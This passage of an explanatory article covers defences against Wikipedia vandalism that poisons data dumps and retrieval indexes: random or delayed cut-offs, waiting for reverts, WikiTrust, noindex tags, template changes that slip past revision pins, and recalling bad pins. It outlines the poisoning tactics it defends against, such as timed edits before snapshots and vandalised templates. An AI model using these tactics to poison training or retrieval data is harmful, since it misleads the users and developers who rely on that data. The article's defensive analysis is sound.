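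Random order would also make no difference if, as seems likely, Wikimedia's new exports use one cut-off time for all English articles. The equivalent defence would be to choose the cut-off at random and announce it only afterwards. A single edit would have the same average chance of capture as under random order, but the results for different articles would no longer be independent, so an outsider who happened to edit many pages just before the cut-off could succeed on most of them at once.

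### Waiting for the revert

The researchers also proposed that Wikimedia hold its copy of each article for a while and apply any corrections trusted editors made in that time before publishing it. With a one-day wait, a program that copied the article with the false mayor at 12:00 would find the 12:20 revert before releasing the text at noon the next day. The wait would help only if the corrections were applied; Mapbox held its copy of the New York slur for two weeks without using the revert.

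According to Carlini and colleagues, giving editors a day instead of five minutes to correct vandalism would raise the share they revert from 50% to 90%. The share still in place would fall fivefold, from 50% to 10%. For an edit made an hour before the reading, it would fall about threefold, from 32% to at most 10%.

Waiting protects better than random order, and there is little reason to combine them because after a day the survival curve is so flat that timing hardly matters. If Cobb's small sample from 2009 represents the slow cases fairly, adding a random order over 24 hours would lower the share from 10% to about 9%. Lengthening the wait to ten days would lower it to between 4% and 6%, but the content would be more than a week older.

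A one-day wait does much less against edits made at random times. With monthly readings, it would lower the upper limit on their chance of capture only from 11% to 10%. It does nothing against damage that nobody notices. The citations of retracted papers that Shi and colleagues studied stayed uncorrected for a median of almost four years, so they would outlast any practical waiting period.

The figures are also averages for English Wikipedia. The paper warns that an attacker could choose quieter articles or languages with fewer moderators, where a day may pass before anyone looks at the edit. A fixed wait gives the least protection on these pages. It might work better to base the wait on attention, for example by holding a page until an experienced editor has made a later change to it, but that editor could still overlook the false name. The paper also considers a gradual series of changes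 that affect what a model learns but look valid to human reviewers. Waiting wouldn't help if reviewers approved each of these changes.

The dump's operator has to decide which corrections to trust. If the program applied every revert, someone could use a malicious one to remove a true statement just before the waiting period ended, leaving no time to undo it. Carlini and colleagues therefore restrict late changes to trusted moderators. This is safer, but it ignores valid corrections by newcomers and unregistered users, who may be the only people on a quiet wiki who know the subject.

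Applying a revert can add a new error to the program's held copy, even when the revert comes from a trusted editor. Suppose someone adds another false statement at 12:10, and the editor who restores the mayor's name at 12:20 doesn't notice it. If the program replaces its held copy with the 12:20 revision, it corrects the name but picks up the other false statement. Going back to revision 1, the last one before the reverted edit, is safer, although this loses any good changes made since.

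### Offline releases with chosen revisions

Volunteers had to choose revisions carefully when they published Wikipedia on DVDs, because they couldn't correct a disc after selling it. Wikipedia's Version 1.0 Editorial Team, formed in 2004, produced collections for places with poor internet access. For Version 0.7, released in early 2010, the team looked for vandalism with a script and manual checks, which delayed the release significantly. The page describing the team's work lists "checking through a list of 22,000 instances of profanities one by one" as an example of a tedious job.

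A few months earlier, Erik Möller of the Wikimedia Foundation had told The Signpost (2009) that a program called WikiTrust might be able to guess the "best recent revision" of an article, which would be very useful for offline copies. WikiTrust estimates the quality of an edit from how much of it later editors keep. Adler, de Alfaro and Pye (2010), in *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism using WikiTrust*, define the quality of a revision *r*, compared with an earlier revision *r⁻* and a later one *r⁺*, as

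q = [d(r⁻, r⁺) − d(r, r⁺)] / d(r⁻, r)

where *d* measures how much two texts differ. For the false mayor, *r⁻* is revision 1, *r* is revision 2 and *r⁺* is revision 3. Revisions 1 and 3 are identical, so d(r⁻, r⁺) is 0. The other two distances are equal, which gives a quality of −1, the score for an edit that someone has undone completely. An edit that later editors leave unchanged scores +1. The program compares each revision with up to six earlier and six later ones. It also gives authors a reputation based on how their past edits fared.

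Adler and colleagues trained a classifier on these scores and tested it on a standard collection of Wikipedia edits. The version intended for choosing revisions rejected 92.4% of the vandalism and wrongly rejected 19.8% of the good revisions. That many false alarms would be a serious problem for a bot that reverts edits, but they matter less for a program that chooses which revision to copy, because it can use another recent one. If 5% of revisions are vandalised, about 0.5% of those the classifier accepts would be vandalised.

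The test also suggests that seeing what happened after an edit mainly helps a program avoid flagging good edits. A classifier with access to later revisions caught 83.5% of vandalism and wrongly flagged 8.2% of good edits. One limited to what was known when the edit was saved caught 82.8% of vandalism but wrongly flagged 17.3% of good edits. Part of the difference may be due to author reputation, which the researchers couldn't use in the test of immediate detection.

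Like the studies that find damage through reverts, WikiTrust misses false text that editors don't notice. If six editors fix commas in the town's article without noticing the false mayor, each of their revisions keeps the name and counts in its favour.

The offline team used WikiTrust to choose revisions for Version 0.8, released in March 2011. The team says it worked well and produced a largely vandalism-free collection, but the team's page gives no error count. The developers later planned to combine WikiTrust with ORES, Wikimedia's machine-learning system for scoring edits. Volunteers haven't kept the method running, though in a March 2026 copy of the page, Wikipedia's Version 1.0 Editorial Team still says it plans to resume choosing revisions this way, based on discussions that began in 2017.

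### Holding new pages back from search engines

English Wikipedia has a waiting period for search indexing of new articles, but not of edits to existing ones. New articles get a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines not to list them, unless their creator has a record of good articles. The tag stays until a patroller reviews the article or 90 days pass, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google* (2026).

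The tag can keep a hoax article out of Google while patrollers review it, which is useful because Google often indexes new articles within minutes. Changes to existing articles often show up in Google's search excerpts just as fast, and the tag gives no protection there, so an edit naming a false mayor in an established article can reach Google before a patroller sees it. The tag may not protect dumps either, since Wikipedia's software adds it when displaying a page and doesn't store it in the database.

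The wait is sometimes much longer than intended. An editor created the article "Nova Scotia Guard" on 1 July 2025, and a patroller reviewed it on 6 September. In February 2026 it was still missing from Google, although DuckDuckGo listed it. A Wikimedia engineer theorized that Google reads such articles within minutes of their creation, finds the tag, and almost never checks again. On 31 March the engineer gave Google a sitemap, a list of the site's pages with the time each last changed. About 300,000 pages entered Google's index between 3 and 6 April, but it isn't clear how many of them the tag had held back.

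The 90-day limit is also a weakness, because search engines can index an article after that time even if nobody has reviewed it. In 2022, patrollers with a backlog of 14,000 articles asked for the limit to be removed. One objection in the discussion, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki*, was that vandals could hide many established articles from search engines by putting the noindex tag in a template, which is content shared across many pages. Another was that mirror sites could remove the tag and rank above Wikipedia for the same text.

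A developer who opposed the change also argued that Wikipedia usually deletes vandalism and attack pages within a few days, so a longer limit would mostly delay legitimate articles. The backlog later fell to 142, and the patrollers dropped the request after repeated objections. The limit therefore works as a backstop while reviewers keep up, but when reviewers fall behind, it lets unreviewed articles through.

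### Templates in a pinned page

Pinning a revision number doesn't always fix what a reader sees. An article's source text often includes a template's name instead of its content, and the wiki software inserts the content when it displays the page. Infoboxes usually work this way. When someone opens an old revision, the software inserts the current version of the template. Images in old revisions can also be replaced by their current versions.

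A user called netvirus gave an example in a request to change this. Editors rename a template and update the article that uses it, and someone then creates an unrelated template under the old name. The article's older revisions still contain the old name, so they now display the unrelated template's content. In another example, on Wikimedia Phabricator, a revision from May 2009 displayed the number of Wikipedia articles as of March 2012 because the software had recalculated it. Someone complained in a separate request there that old pages gradually fill with broken templates and deleted images.

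This gives vandals a way around a pin. If someone adds a false statement to a template, that statement can appear in every article that uses the template, even in old revisions. A hash of an article's source text would still match, because that text hasn't changed. A hash of the displayed page would reveal the change, but it would also stop matching after every harmless update to the template.

The simplest remedy is to store the displayed text that the system uses, hash that copy, and never fetch the page again under the same pin. The alternative is to pin every template and image along with the article. An extension announced on The Mail Archive tries to match old revisions with templates and images from the same period, but the announcement calls this feature optional and experimental. Either way, the developer still has to check that the templates weren't vandalised when the page was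 read.

### Recalling a bad pin

Every rule will sometimes choose a false revision, so a developer needs a way to withdraw pins. The system should store each passage with its page, revision number, hash and the time it was read. A program can then check at intervals whether someone has reverted, hidden or deleted a pinned revision, and replace the passage if necessary. In the example with the false mayor, an hourly check starting at noon would find the 12:20 revert at 13:00. Good pins would stay unchanged, which keeps the index more stable than replacing all of it every hour.

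Wikimedia already publishes much of the information this requires. Its MediaWiki History table, released monthly, marks revisions that a later edit reverted. *Wiki-Reliability* (2021), a dataset built from the warning notices that editors place on unreliable articles, used these marks to exclude all reverted revisions, because vandals sometimes add or remove the notices. It relied on the table because comparing fingerprints across Wikipedia's entire history would have required too much computing.

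The table detects exact restorations of earlier text, so it would miss a correction to the mayor's name if the editor also rewrote the paragraph. It also marks good edits as reverted when a vandal or an opponent in an edit war undoes them. Automatic recall could therefore let someone remove true statements from an index by reverting them. A developer could limit automatic recall to reverts by trusted editors and send the rest to a human reviewer, who might make the same kind of mistake as Mapbox's reviewer.

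A monthly table is too slow for a system that answers questions every day. Such a system would need to check page histories directly or use Wikimedia Enterprise's feed.

Planted text is harder to withdraw once other people have copies. Adler and colleagues noted that the only remedy for vandalism on a published DVD was a new edition, which cost money and might contain new vandalism. A dataset's publisher can more easily release a list of withdrawn revision numbers, but users have to look for the list and apply it. A site owner who wants a page removed from search results also has to wait for the search engine. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, Google drops a page after its crawler reads the page again and finds a noindex tag.

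Withdrawing the pin doesn't change the weights of a model that has already trained on the false text. But the developer can learn from the withdrawal which document to leave out of future training, and what to ask the current model to check whether the false name had any effect.
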